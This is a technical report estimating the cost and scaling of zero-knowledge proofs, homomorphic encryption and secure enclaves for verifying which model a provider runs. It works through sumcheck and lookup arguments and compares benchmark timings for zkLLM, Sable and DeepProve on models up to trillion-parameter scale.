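# Costs and barriers to scaling zero-knowledge proofs, homomorphic encryption and secure enclaves to frontier-scale AI models

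## Three techniques and how their cost is counted

Zero-knowledge proofs, homomorphic encryption and secure enclaves are three ways to run a computation on somebody else's computer without having to trust its owner completely. A zero-knowledge proof shows, without revealing the private inputs, that a stated computation took place. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read. A secure enclave is an area of a chip, or more recently a whole virtual machine with its graphics processors (GPUs), that the hardware isolates from the machine's owner. Cryptographers introduced zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s, and Craig Gentry described the first scheme for arbitrary computation on encrypted data in 2009. Large language models are among the most demanding computations anyone has applied these techniques to.

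When a company sells answers from a model with a trillion parameters (also called weights, the numbers that training sets), an outsider may want to check, without receiving the weights, that the company ran the model it named. A smaller model is cheaper to run, and the customer sees only the text that comes back. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes serving a smaller model than advertised as one of several deviations that are hard to detect from outside. A provider may also serve a more heavily quantized model than it advertises, which stores each weight in fewer bits.

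Regulators have a similar problem with training. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of around 10^25 operations of training compute for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that enforcement relies on developers' own reports.

### What each technique guarantees

In a zero-knowledge proof, the company is the prover. It first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them. For each answer, it produces a proof that a model with exactly those weights gives that output for that prompt. The outsider is the verifier and checks the proof, typically in seconds or less, without seeing any weights. The guarantee depends on mathematical assumptions about the proof system, so the outsider doesn't have to trust the company or the maker of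 its chips. If the company publishes the proof, anyone can check it.

The guarantee covers only the statement the proof encodes. Most current systems prove a version of the model that uses integers or fixed-point numbers, because the proofs work over a finite field, where arithmetic is exact. GPUs normally run the model in floating point, with rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this mismatch for checking answers but not for checking training, where the aim is to show that a particular sequence of GPU operations happened.

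A second gap concerns the weights. Xia and colleagues cite an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider keeps the architecture and parameter count of a large model but chooses weights that reduce the computation to a much smaller one. The proof still verifies, so an outsider needs some link between the commitment and the advertised model, such as benchmark results that the provider has proved under the same commitment.

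Homomorphic encryption protects the customer's data. The customer encrypts the prompt under a key that only they hold, the server runs the model on the ciphertext, and the customer decrypts the result. Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026) explain in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* that the server learns neither the input nor the output. CKKS, the scheme most used for neural networks, computes approximately on numbers packed into a ciphertext. The customer must trust the cryptography to keep the prompt secret and the server to do the right computation.

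So homomorphic encryption alone does not let an outsider check that the company ran the model it claims to have run. A dishonest company could apply a model a tenth of the size to the ciphertext, and the customer would still decrypt a well-formed answer. Xia and colleagues likewise class private inference as work on confidentiality, "not verifiability". The company could add a zero-knowledge proof that it had carried out the encrypted computation correctly, but the proof would have to cover a computation that encryption had already made far larger. An auditor might still want encryption to keep its own inputs private, for example to put test questions to a model without the company reading them.

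Running even a small model on encrypted input is slow. Lim and colleagues list three GPU systems that do this with BERT-Base, a 2018 model with about 110 million parameters. Thor takes 602 seconds and Tricycle takes about 101. Powerformer takes 344 seconds, but its developers replaced some of the model's functions with ones that need less computation and retrained it, so it runs a somewhat different model.

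A secure enclave runs the computation in its ordinary form. The hardware blocks the machine's owner from reading or changing what is inside. It also signs an attestation, a report that identifies the device and the firmware and software running on it. The outsider compares this report with the expected values. If the attested software checks the weights against a published fingerprint before loading them, the outsider also learns which model produced the answer.

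In return, the outsider has to trust the chip's vendor and the enclave's implementation. Many customers accept this, and Lim and colleagues name companies that already use enclaves because they are relatively easy to deploy. States would find it harder to accept in an agreement with each other, because a handful of vendors own the designs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that international verification cannot depend on any single firm's supply chain, and estimate that new chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

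### The arithmetic of an ordinary run

Judging the cost of these techniques requires knowing the cost of the unprotected computation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represent each token as a long list of numbers, and pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Most of the work is multiplying the lists by matrices of weights.

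In those multiplications, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. A pass through the model therefore needs about two operations per parameter per token, the rule that the research group EleutherAI gives in EleutherAI's *transformer math*:

weight-layer operations ≈ 2 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

Training needs about three times as much, since the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, costs twice the forward pass.

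Attention scales differently because each token is compared with the others, so doubling the input length quadruples the work. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from the online textbook How To Scale Your Model by engineers then at Google DeepMind, gives the ratio of attention work to weight work as about T/8D for a model of typical proportions. Here T is the number of tokens and D is the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents one token). With a width of about 8,000, attention takes as much work as the weight layers only at around 64,000 tokens.

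Reading a prompt and writing an answer also load the hardware differently. The model can process all the tokens of a prompt in one pass, so each weight the GPU fetches from memory serves many tokens. It writes an answer one token at a time, and every new token needs another pass. To avoid recomputing the earlier tokens, the server keeps some of their intermediate results in memory, in the key-value cache. If a technique adds a fixed overhead to each pass, a 500-token answer incurs it about 500 times, compared with once for the prompt.

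A model's weights take two bytes each at 16-bit precision, so the 405 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 need about 810 gigabytes (GB) of memory. At 8 bits they would need half that.

Many of the largest models use a design called mixture of experts. In most layers, it replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, because the next token may need any expert and the server has to keep them all available. The active parameters, those used for a given token, determine the amount of arithmetic. When encryption prevents the server from reading the data, it also hides the router's choice, so the server cannot simply skip the unused experts to save their arithmetic.

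### A trillion-parameter example

The example used to compare later measurements is a mixture-of-experts model with one trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active per token, 8-bit weights and a prompt of 2,048 tokens. The weights alone take up about one terabyte (TB), which requires 13 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Processing the prompt takes 2 × 32 billion × 2,048, or about 1.3 × 10^14, operations in the weight layers. An Nvidia A100, the GPU used for many of the published proof measurements, has a peak rate of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so one card would need about 0.4 seconds at that rate. A 500-token answer adds about 3.2 × 10^13 operations, a quarter of the number for the prompt, spread over about 500 passes through the model.

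Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has almost exactly this shape. *Kimi K2.6*, its page on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, lists one trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and 61 layers with a width of 7,168. Each mixture layer has 384 experts, from which the router selects 8 for each token, plus one shared expert that every token uses.

Those dimensions are consistent with the published totals. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, or 44 million weights. Sixty of the layers hold 385 experts each, for a total of 1.02 trillion weights. Each token passes through nine experts in each of those layers. These account for 23.8 billion of the active parameters, leaving about 8 billion for attention, the one ordinary layer and the vocabulary tables. Moonshot distributes the model in a 4-bit format, so its files are roughly half the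 size of the example's.

If the attention heads together are as wide as the model, the same dimensions give an estimated 7 × 10^12 operations for comparing all pairs of 2,048 tokens, or between 5 and 6 percent of the work in the weight layers. At the model's full context of 256,000 tokens, attention would take about seven times as much work as the weight layers. Text generation does not require comparisons with later tokens, and skipping them would halve the attention work in both cases.

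The active parameter count can also understate how many weights a model uses on a whole prompt. Each token uses only 8 of the 384 routed experts, but 2,048 tokens require over 16,000 selections in every mixture layer, an average of about 43 per expert. Unless the routing is very uneven, a prompt of this length uses nearly all of the trillion weights. A prover that has to account for every weight it uses therefore benefits much less from the mixture design than one would expect from the figure of 32 billion.

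Larger open models now exist. Mistral Large 4, whose weights the French company Mistral released in October 2026, also has a trillion parameters but activates 52 billion of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Moonshot's newer model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Weights at 8 bits | Weight-layer operations for 2,048 tokens |
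|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, and Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 1 TB | 1.3 × 10^14 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 1 TB | 2.1 × 10^14 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 2.8 TB | 4.3 × 10^14 |

### The overhead factor

The overhead factor is the time or other computing resources that a protected or proved computation uses, divided by what the same computation uses when run normally. A factor of 1 means that the protection or proof adds no overhead. For enclaves, researchers often quote a percentage instead, and a slowdown of 8 percent is a factor of 1.08. For proofs, the factor is usually in the hundreds or thousands.

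The overhead factor depends on which ordinary running time the proof is compared with. Xia and colleagues timed zkLLM, a proof system for language models, on one layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 2,048 tokens. The proof took 47.8 seconds on an A100, and they report an overhead of 249 times, which implies an ordinary run of 0.19 seconds. At its peak rate, an A100 would need about 0.09 seconds for the weight layers of the entire model and about 0.003 seconds for one of its 32 layers. The 0.19 seconds therefore looks like the time for the whole model. If it is, the overhead for a complete pass is nearer 8,000 times, since 32 such proofs would take about 25 minutes.

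Their factor for VeriLoRA, by contrast, seems too high. VeriLoRA proves single steps of fine-tuning, in which a small add-on learns while the base model stays fixed. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens, Xia and colleagues measured a proving time of 253 seconds and a factor of 11,100, which implies that an ordinary step takes 0.023 seconds. An A100 cannot finish even the forward pass that quickly. VeriLoRA's developers put the factor at about 1,000, which is more consistent with the A100's speed. Proving times are safer to use than these factors because they do not depend on the time given for an ordinary step.

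A ratio of running times also leaves out several other requirements, including memory capacity, which is a hard limit. A VeriLoRA step on a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens peaked at 56.2 GB of GPU memory, so it cannot run on a 40 GB A100, while the 80 GB version finished it in 327 seconds. Ordinary server memory can run out too. DeepProve, which can prove a whole generated answer at once, needed 60 GB of it for a 64-token prompt and 260 GB for 1,024 tokens, on a model with only 0.27 billion parameters.

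Setup time is counted separately from proving time because the prover runs setup only once per model. On the same small model, DeepProve's setup took between 295 and 460 seconds, longer than the 270 seconds it needed to prove the 64-token prompt. Spread over a thousand answers, setup adds less than half a second to each. A company would have to repeat it every time it changed the model's weights.

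The outsider does the computing needed to verify a proof, and it is not always trivial. Xia and colleagues checked a zkLLM proof in a tiny fraction of a second, but checking a VeriLoRA proof took 14 to 31 percent of the time needed to produce it. For the 7-billion-parameter step with 2,048 tokens, that was about 40 seconds. A regulator that wanted to check millions of such proofs would need its own computing budget.

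The monetary cost of a job depends on its running time, the number of machines it uses and their rental price. Protection can multiply this cost by more than it multiplies the running time, because a provider normally serves many customers in one batch and shares each read of the model's weights among them. A test that runs a single query without this sharing overstates the cost of an ordinary answer, which makes protection look relatively cheaper. Delay matters separately from money. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can send its answer immediately and deliver the proof an hour later, using whatever machines are idle, but with homomorphic encryption the customer has no answer until the slow computation ends.

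Finally, a factor measured on a small model may not hold for a large one. VeriLoRA's 13-billion-parameter model has 86 percent more parameters than its 7-billion-parameter model, and the ordinary work rises roughly in step, but proving time at 2,048 tokens rose only 29 percent, from 253 to 327 seconds. Much of the prover's work depends on the number of intermediate values, which grows with the model's width, while the number of weights grows with the square of the width. Scaling up the 7-billion-parameter result in proportion would have overestimated the proving time at 470 seconds. It could also have missed that the larger job would not fit on a 40 GB card.

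The mix of work also changes with model size. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with a width of 768, attention over 1,024 tokens adds about a fifth to the computation done with the weights. In the trillion-parameter example, it adds less than 3 percent at that length. A technique that handles matrix multiplication well and attention badly will therefore look worse on GPT-2 than on the large model at the same input length. Sometimes there is no overhead figure for a larger model because the technique fails to run on it. DeepProve ran the 0.27-billion-parameter model, but Xia and colleagues could not get it to prove a 7-billion-parameter model in any configuration they tried.

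## zkLLM: proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model

zkLLM was the first zero-knowledge proof system designed specifically for large language models, and many later systems follow the same steps. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, assume that the company running the model has published its architecture and keeps only the weights secret. Unlike DeepProve, zkLLM proves a single pass, in which 2,048 tokens go in and the model's scores for the next token come out.

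### Fixed-point numbers and the commitment

The proof works over a finite field, so zkLLM must first convert the model's numbers to integers. It multiplies every weight and every activation (an intermediate value that depends on the prompt) by 2^16, or 65,536, and rounds the result. A weight of 0.75 becomes 49,152. The field has about 2^254 elements, which leaves ample room for long sums of products. Multiplying two scaled numbers gives a result scaled by 2^32, so the prover must periodically divide by 2^16 and round again. Rounding is harder to prove than multiplication because field arithmetic has no built-in way to compare sizes or drop low digits.

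The conversion hardly affects the model's quality. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.520 to 6.528.

Next, the company commits to the weights. zkLLM uses a scheme called Hyrax, which relies on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. The company arranges the weights in rows and assigns a fixed public point to each position in a row. It then multiplies each point by the weight in that position and adds up the results, which is called multi-scalar multiplication. The resulting point for each row commits the company to all the weights in that row. To cheat by finding different weights with the same sum, it would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on an ordinary computer. Adding a random term keeps the weights hidden. For the 13-billion-parameter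 Llama 2, this one-off step took 986 seconds and produced an 11 MB commitment.

When a prompt arrives, the prover runs the integer version of the model and keeps the intermediate values, including the result of each matrix product, the attention scores and the remainders from rounding. These values, the input and the weights together form the witness.

### Proving a matrix product by sumcheck

Most of a model's ordinary arithmetic is matrix multiplication, C = AB, where A holds the activations, with one row per token, and B holds the weights. The verifier checks a random linear combination of C's entries instead of checking each entry separately.

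For a list of two numbers, f(0) and f(1), the formula (1 − r) × f(0) + r × f(1) gives the first number when r is 0, the second when r is 1, and a blend for any other r in the field. For a longer list, the prover writes each position in binary and blends once per binary digit. The resulting function is the list's multilinear extension, written with a tilde in formulas. If two lists differ in even one entry, their extensions differ at almost every point, so comparing the extensions at one random point can replace comparing all the entries.

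For a matrix product, the verifier picks a random point u for the rows and v for the columns. The claim that C = AB then becomes

C̃(u, v) = Σₖ Ã(u, k) × B̃(k, v)

where k runs over the dimension that A and B share.

If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the verifier picks u = 3 and v = 2. Combining the rows of A with weights −2 and 3 gives (7, 8), and combining the columns of B with weights −1 and 2 gives (7, 9). Applying the first pair of weights to the rows of C and the second pair to its columns gives 121, which equals 7 × 7 + 8 × 9.

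Sumcheck is for sums with thousands of terms or more, but one round of it also works on this two-term sum, which the verifier could simply add up. The prover turns the two short lists into the functions 7 + x and 7 + 2x, which give the listed values at x = 0 and x = 1. It then sends their product, g(x) = 49 + 21x + 2x². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 49 + 72 = 121, picks another random number, say 5, and computes g(5) = 204. It still has to confirm that the two functions equal 12 and 17 at x = 5, which multiply to 204. These are single values of the extensions of A and B, Ã(3, 5) and B̃(5, 2).

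Suppose a dishonest prover had changed the 50 in C to 51. The blended total would be 127, and the prover would have to send a false quadratic to match it. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, and the verifier chooses from about 2^254 numbers, so the chance that it picks a point where the false quadratic agrees with the true one is negligible.

Each round halves the length of the lists, so a sum of 2^n terms takes n rounds. The verifier's random choices must come after the prover's messages. To produce a proof that anyone can check later, provers usually derive these choices from a hash of the messages so far, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir transformation.

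The sumcheck takes much less work than the multiplication at realistic sizes. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 has a width of 5,120. Multiplying the activations for 2,048 tokens by a 5,120 by 5,120 weight matrix takes 2,048 × 5,120 × 5,120, or about 5.4 × 10^10, multiplications. For the sumcheck, the prover blends the 10.5 million activations and the 26.2 million weights into two lists of 5,120 numbers each, then runs the rounds on those lists. The prover goes through about 3.7 × 10^7 table entries, roughly 1,500 times fewer than the multiplications in the product.

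Sumcheck needs dimensions that are powers of two, so a simple prover pads 5,120 to 8,192 with zeros, which more than doubles the size of the two tables, to 8.4 × 10^7 entries. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, found that the usual method often needs about four field multiplications per original matrix entry. Their prover skips the zeros, and it can precompute products because the converted numbers are small. The main remaining work is about one field addition per entry, and they estimate that this part runs nearly ten times faster.

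zkLLM works backwards from the model's output to the prompt. Each sumcheck ends with claims about single values of its two input tables. The claim about the activations becomes the starting point for proving the operation before it, and the prover later settles the claim about the weights by opening the commitment.

### Proving softmax, activations and rounding by lookup

Sumcheck handles sums and products, but a transformer also needs exponentials, square roots and rounding. zkLLM handles these with a lookup argument. The prover and verifier agree on a table of valid input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

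The argument rests on an identity between fractions. Let S be the list of values the prover used, T the table, and m the number of times each table entry occurs in S. Every value in S comes from the table exactly when some choice of counts satisfies

Σᵢ 1/(X + Sᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(X + Tⱼ)

Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the prover used 1, 3 and 1. The counts are 0, 2, 0 and 1, and both sides equal 2/(X + 1) + 1/(X + 3). If the prover had used a 7, the left side would contain 1/(X + 7), which no counts could produce on the right. The prover commits to its values and counts, the verifier picks a random number for X, and sumcheck proves that the two sums agree. When the table represents a function, the prover first combines each input x and output y into one number, x + αy, using a random α from the verifier.

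The work grows in proportion to the number of lookups plus the size of the table, so the tables have to stay small. A table covering every 32-bit input would have over four billion entries. For rounding, zkLLM splits a number into a quotient and a remainder and looks them up in separate tables, so the table sizes add instead of multiplying. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, each table had 2^16 entries. zkGPT handles division and square roots in a related way. The prover supplies the answer and proves it lies in the right range. This takes one range check, while some earlier systems needed hundreds or thousands of relations.

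Softmax needs more care because each output depends on a whole row of scores, so no table could list all the cases. In the attention step, it turns the row into positive weights that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In zkLLM, the prover first subtracts a number from every score in the row, chosen so that the exponentials add up to 1 without division. It proves only that the resulting row has the right total within a small tolerance, not how it found the number.

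The prover then writes each shifted score as five 16-bit digits. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so the prover can look up each digit in its own small table and multiply the results. The three lowest digits make so little difference that zkLLM treats their exponentials as 1 and only checks that the digits are valid. Sun and colleagues put the resulting error at about the level of ordinary 16-bit rounding. The activation functions in the feed-forward networks use the same method, because they rely on the sigmoid function, which is a softmax over two numbers.

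This means softmax, a minor part of an ordinary run, takes a lot of computation to prove. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 40 attention heads per layer, and each head compares the tokens separately. At 2,048 tokens, each layer produces 40 × 2,048², or about 168 million, scores. Each score is split into five digits with one lookup per digit, so a layer needs more than 800 million lookups.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) breaks down the measured proving time of a related system, which proves how well a finished model performs on inputs that an auditor chooses. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, at 512 tokens, softmax took 56 to 64 percent of the proving time. Sumchecks for the weight matrices took only 4 to 6 seconds in total.

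### Opening the commitments, and the 2024 results

Once the proof has worked back to the prompt, the verifier has a set of claims, each giving the value of a weight matrix's extension at a random point. To prove these claims, the prover opens its commitments to the matrices, showing that each extension has the claimed value without revealing anything else about the matrix. With Hyrax, the work of opening these commitments grows in proportion to the number of weights. The prover also opens its commitments to the intermediate values used in the lookups.

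Sun and colleagues timed the whole process on one A100 with 40 GB of memory. All the figures below are for 2,048 tokens. OPT is a family of open models from Meta.

| Model | Committing to the weights, once | Proving one pass | Memory used | Checking the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 11.8 s | 73.9 s | 1.9 GB | 0.34 s |
| OPT-1.3B | 127 s | 221 s | 3.7 GB | 0.90 s |
| OPT-13B | 1,270 s | 713 s | 22.9 GB | 3.7 s |
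| Llama-2-7B | 531 s | 620 s | 15.5 GB | 2.4 s |
| Llama-2-13B | 986 s | 803 s | 23.1 GB | 4.0 s |

The proof for the largest model was 188 kilobytes. Proving a model that large was a big step in 2024, because zkML, the system Sun and colleagues used for comparison, ran out of memory on anything larger than the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2.

An A100 running at its peak rate would need 0.17 seconds to compute the weight layers of the same 13-billion-parameter pass. The proof took about 4,700 times that long, or about 2,300 times as long as the computation would take at half the peak rate.

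zkGPT followed in 2025 and did without a GPU. Qu and colleagues proved a pass through GPT-2 in under 25 seconds on a CPU server, 185 times faster than one earlier system and 279 times faster than another. This was the small GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and probably a very short input. Xia and colleagues infer from the matrix dimensions that it had 32 tokens, which would make the cost 0.68 seconds per token. zkLLM needed 0.39 seconds per token for a model a hundred times larger, with the advantages of a GPU and a much longer input over which to spread the fixed costs.

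### Where the time goes

Xia and colleagues' November 2026 measurements of zkLLM also show how long each step takes. They added timers to a refactored version of the public code, without changing what it proves, and sorted the timed parts into eight categories. They ran one layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a 40 GB A100, using prompts of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens because the code does not support shorter ones. The first column below comes from a single run and the second from two. The seconds for each step are calculated from the shares they report.

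| | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Opening commitments | 12.1 s (36%) | 12.2 s (26%) |
| Recomputing the witness | 10.8 s (32%) | 21.0 s (44%) |
| Everything else | 10.8 s (32%) | 14.6 s (31%) |
| Total for one layer | 33.6 s | 47.8 s |

Doubling the input raised the total time by only 42 percent, because the opening time stayed almost the same while the time for the witness nearly doubled. The witness became the largest part of the total.

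Xia and colleagues report an overhead of 341 times for 1,024 tokens and 249 times for 2,048 tokens. Both figures seem to be the time to prove one layer divided by the time to run the whole model. If so, proving all 32 layers takes about 11,000 times as long as running them at 1,024 tokens, and about 8,000 times as long at 2,048.

Sumcheck needs 1,500 times fewer steps than the matrix product it proves, but the prover must still calculate the product, C. The overhead is large because zkLLM does this with slow, exact arithmetic. One layer of the 7-billion-parameter model has about 200 million weights, so 2,048 tokens require about 4 × 10^11 multiplications. If nearly all of the 21 seconds of witness time goes to these multiplications, the card performs about 2 × 10^10 of them per second. Its tensor cores, which do most of the calculations in an ordinary run, can perform nearly 8,000 times as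 many 16-bit multiplications per second.

Much of this gap comes from the width of the field. A GPU has to store a 254-bit number as eight 32-bit words, and multiplying two such numbers takes 64 word multiplications, plus the work of reducing the result modulo the prime. zkLLM doesn't use the tensor cores for this. Commitments take even more computation because each number in them has to multiply a point on the elliptic curve, which takes a long series of wide multiplications. Lookups require additional commitments. For an operation that a GPU normally does in a few instructions, the prover commits to the values it looked up and to their reciprocals in the fraction identity.

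Xia and colleagues also tested whether better engineering would help. They made four changes to the prover, one after another, and timed a layer with 1,024 tokens on a different server, where the starting point was 29.1 seconds:

- Keeping the prover running between stages, instead of restarting it, saved 2.3 seconds.
- Pippenger's method, a standard shortcut for multi-scalar multiplication, added 1.3 seconds. It made the small openings a third slower and hardly changed the large ones.
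- Keeping the witness in integer form throughout added 2.2 seconds on this server, though the same change saved 4.8 seconds on the first one.
- Keeping intermediate values on the GPU instead of writing them to disk saved 1.3 seconds.

After all four changes, the layer took 29.0 seconds. The last two timings combine runs from both servers, so the individual effects are known less precisely than the timings are reported. Xia and colleagues say that this sequence of changes does not establish a limit on what software could achieve.

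A more serious problem is that the code they timed does not tie the proof to the values of the weights, so a prover could alter the weights and the proof would still pass. A complete proof would have to include this link, which might take more computation. Its absence may also help explain why checking a layer took less than 20 microseconds, whereas Sun and colleagues needed 2.4 seconds to check the whole model.

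Published times for zkLLM on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 vary by a factor of four. Xia and colleagues' timing implies 25.5 minutes for the whole model. Sun and colleagues' original paper gives 620 seconds (about 10 minutes), and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives 388 seconds (about 6.5 minutes). Xia and colleagues used the refactored code and a slower variant of the A100. Sun and colleagues may also have left the witness out of their proving time. Excluding it from Xia and colleagues' time would reduce that to about 14 minutes.

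Redesigning the proof system has helped far more than tuning zkLLM did. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover that works over a 31-bit field, so each element fits in one machine word. It replaces elliptic-curve commitments with hash-based ones and needs one lookup per attention score instead of five. On one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, Sable proved a pass of 4,096 tokens through the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in 92.5 seconds. Running the same integer model without a proof took 1.86 seconds, so proving took about 50 times as long.

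Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because it ran on a newer GPU with 3.5 times as many cores. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. The most likely next token also matches between the integer model Sable proves and the 16-bit original only 86 percent of the time, so a provider would have to serve the integer version to its customers.

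### How the cost grows with the model and the input

The steps above give a rough formula for the proving time. With P parameters, L layers, H attention heads per layer, a width of D and an input of T tokens, it is

proving time ≈ a × P + b × L × T × D + c × L × H × T² + e × P × T

where a, b, c and e depend on the proof system and the hardware. The first term is for the weights, which the prover blends and opens once per proof, however long the input is. The second covers the activations, and with them most of the rounding and the activation functions. The third covers the attention scores, and the last is the calculation of the witness. In a mixture-of-experts model, P in the last term means active parameters, while in the first term it can mean all of them.

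Measurements support the first term fairly well. Openings took a steady 12 seconds in zkLLM, and Xia and colleagues found that opening the fixed weights in a fine-tuning proof took about 11.5 seconds at every input length from 64 to 2,048 tokens. The one-off commitment to the weights also grows with the number of parameters. From OPT-125M to OPT-13B, model size increases by a factor of 104 and zkLLM's commitment time by a factor of 108. *zkLLMPoT* shows similar scaling, at 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters.

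Proving time grows much more slowly than that. From OPT-350M to OPT-6.7B, the number of parameters grows 19-fold, but zkLLM's proving time grows only 4.9-fold, from 111 to 548 seconds. The product of layers and width grows 5.3-fold, from 24 × 1,024 to 32 × 4,096, so the activations seem to account for most of the time in these runs. Sun and colleagues add that larger tables make better use of the GPU. The last term barely shows in their figures, which is another reason to suspect that they left out the witness.

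In *zkLLMPoT*, a 104-fold increase in parameters raised proving time 8.3-fold, from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds at 512 tokens. The number of attention heads also affected the time. Multiplying out the attention scores took 4.6 seconds for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 12 heads in each of 28 layers, and 10.3 seconds for OPT-1.3B, which has 32 heads in each of 24. OPT-1.3B is slightly smaller but has 2.3 times as many heads in total, and this step took 2.2 times as long.

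The quadratic term matters most for long inputs. Solberg proved 16,384 tokens in 253 seconds as four separate sequences of 4,096 tokens, and in 398 seconds as one sequence. The single sequence has four times as many attention scores as the four short ones together, and the rest of the work is about the same. If the extra 144 seconds come entirely from attention, then attention accounts for about 48 of the 253 seconds, or 19 percent, and about 193 of the 398 seconds, or nearly half. A sequence of 32,768 tokens didn't fit in the card's 96 GB of memory.

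Solberg also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters per token. Proving 4,096 tokens took 84.7 seconds, compared with 121.8 seconds for Qwen3-32B, a model of similar total size that uses all its parameters for every token. Using about a tenth of the parameters per token cut the proving time by only 30 percent. Sable proves only the experts that each token selects, but the commitment covers all the weights, and using fewer experts doesn't reduce the attention work.

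Proving several prompts together spreads the work on the weights across them. With four sequences instead of one, the time for the mixture model rose by a factor of only 2.15, to 181.9 seconds. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable, proved a batch of 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens each in 223 seconds on one H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores. The model was Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion per token. Unlike Sable, FlashProve keeps the weights hidden, and per active parameter and token it took a sixth to an eleventh of the time Sable took on its mixture model. The short prompts helped, because attention is a small part of the work at 1,024 tokens. By default, each of these proofs checks only the token that follows the prompt.

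## DeepProve and Attestable: faster proofs over whole sequences

zkLLM and zkGPT prove a single pass through a model, which is enough to check one token. Customers usually buy answers of hundreds of tokens. A company could prove a separate pass for each new token, but it would repeat nearly all of the work each time. The proof for the first new token covers the entire prompt, and the proof for the second covers the prompt again plus one more token. With a prompt of T tokens and an answer of n tokens, the separate proofs together cover

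n × T + n(n − 1)/2

token positions. In the trillion-parameter example, a 2,048-token prompt and a 500-token answer come to about 1.15 million positions, although the final sequence has only about 2,550 tokens.

### One proof for the whole answer

An ordinary server avoids this repetition with its key-value cache. A prover could do the same, but it would then have to prove that every value it read from the cache was the one it had stored there. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) avoids both the repetition and the cache proofs by certifying the finished sequence rather than the process that generated it.

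This works because the answer already exists when proving starts. In a language model, each token receives information only from the tokens before it, so one pass over the prompt and answer together reproduces the scores the model computed at every step. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the answer is "Paris" followed by a full stop. The prover proves one pass over the whole text, then shows that "Paris" scored highest after "is" and that the full stop scored highest after "Paris". If the provider picks tokens at random according to their scores, as many do, the proof must also cover the random choice.

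The proof now has to account for the intermediate values of the whole sequence at once. Unless the prover can process them in pieces, it needs more memory as the sequence gets longer.

### DeepProve on small models

Most of DeepProve's developers work at Lagrange Labs, a company that builds proof systems. DeepProve reports proving 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model, both on ordinary CPU servers. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised throughput to 1,855 tokens per minute and reduced the memory each machine needed.

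Gailly and colleagues say that DeepProve is 20 to 60 times faster than earlier systems. Most of that speedup probably comes from proving the whole sequence once. On GPT-2, DeepProve took 0.34 to 0.47 seconds per token, which is at most twice as fast as zkGPT's 0.68 seconds. But a zkGPT user would have to prove a full pass for every new token, which takes 21.8 seconds, or 23 to 64 times as long as DeepProve's per-token times for the two models.

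Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve themselves on Gemma 3 270M, using an 80 GB A100. They tested prompts alone and prompts with generated answers.

| Prompt + answer, in tokens | Proving time | Server memory | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 270 s | 60 GB | 12.7 MB | 2.8 s |
| 64 + 32 | 352 s | 72 GB | 14.0 MB | 3.1 s |
| 64 + 128 | 519 s | 96 GB | 15.3 MB | 3.3 s |
| 256 | 509 s | 95 GB | 15.3 MB | 3.3 s |
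| 64 + 512 | 1,319 s | 254 GB | 18.1 MB | 3.9 s |
| 256 + 512 | 1,465 s | 254 GB | 18.1 MB | 4.5 s |
| 1,024 | 1,278 s | 260 GB | 18.1 MB | 5.1 s |

Proving a sequence of 192 tokens took about as much work as proving one of 256, and 576 tokens took about as much as 1,024. This would be expected if DeepProve pads every sequence to the next power of two, as simple versions of sumcheck do. If so, an answer that goes one token past a power of two could nearly double the work.

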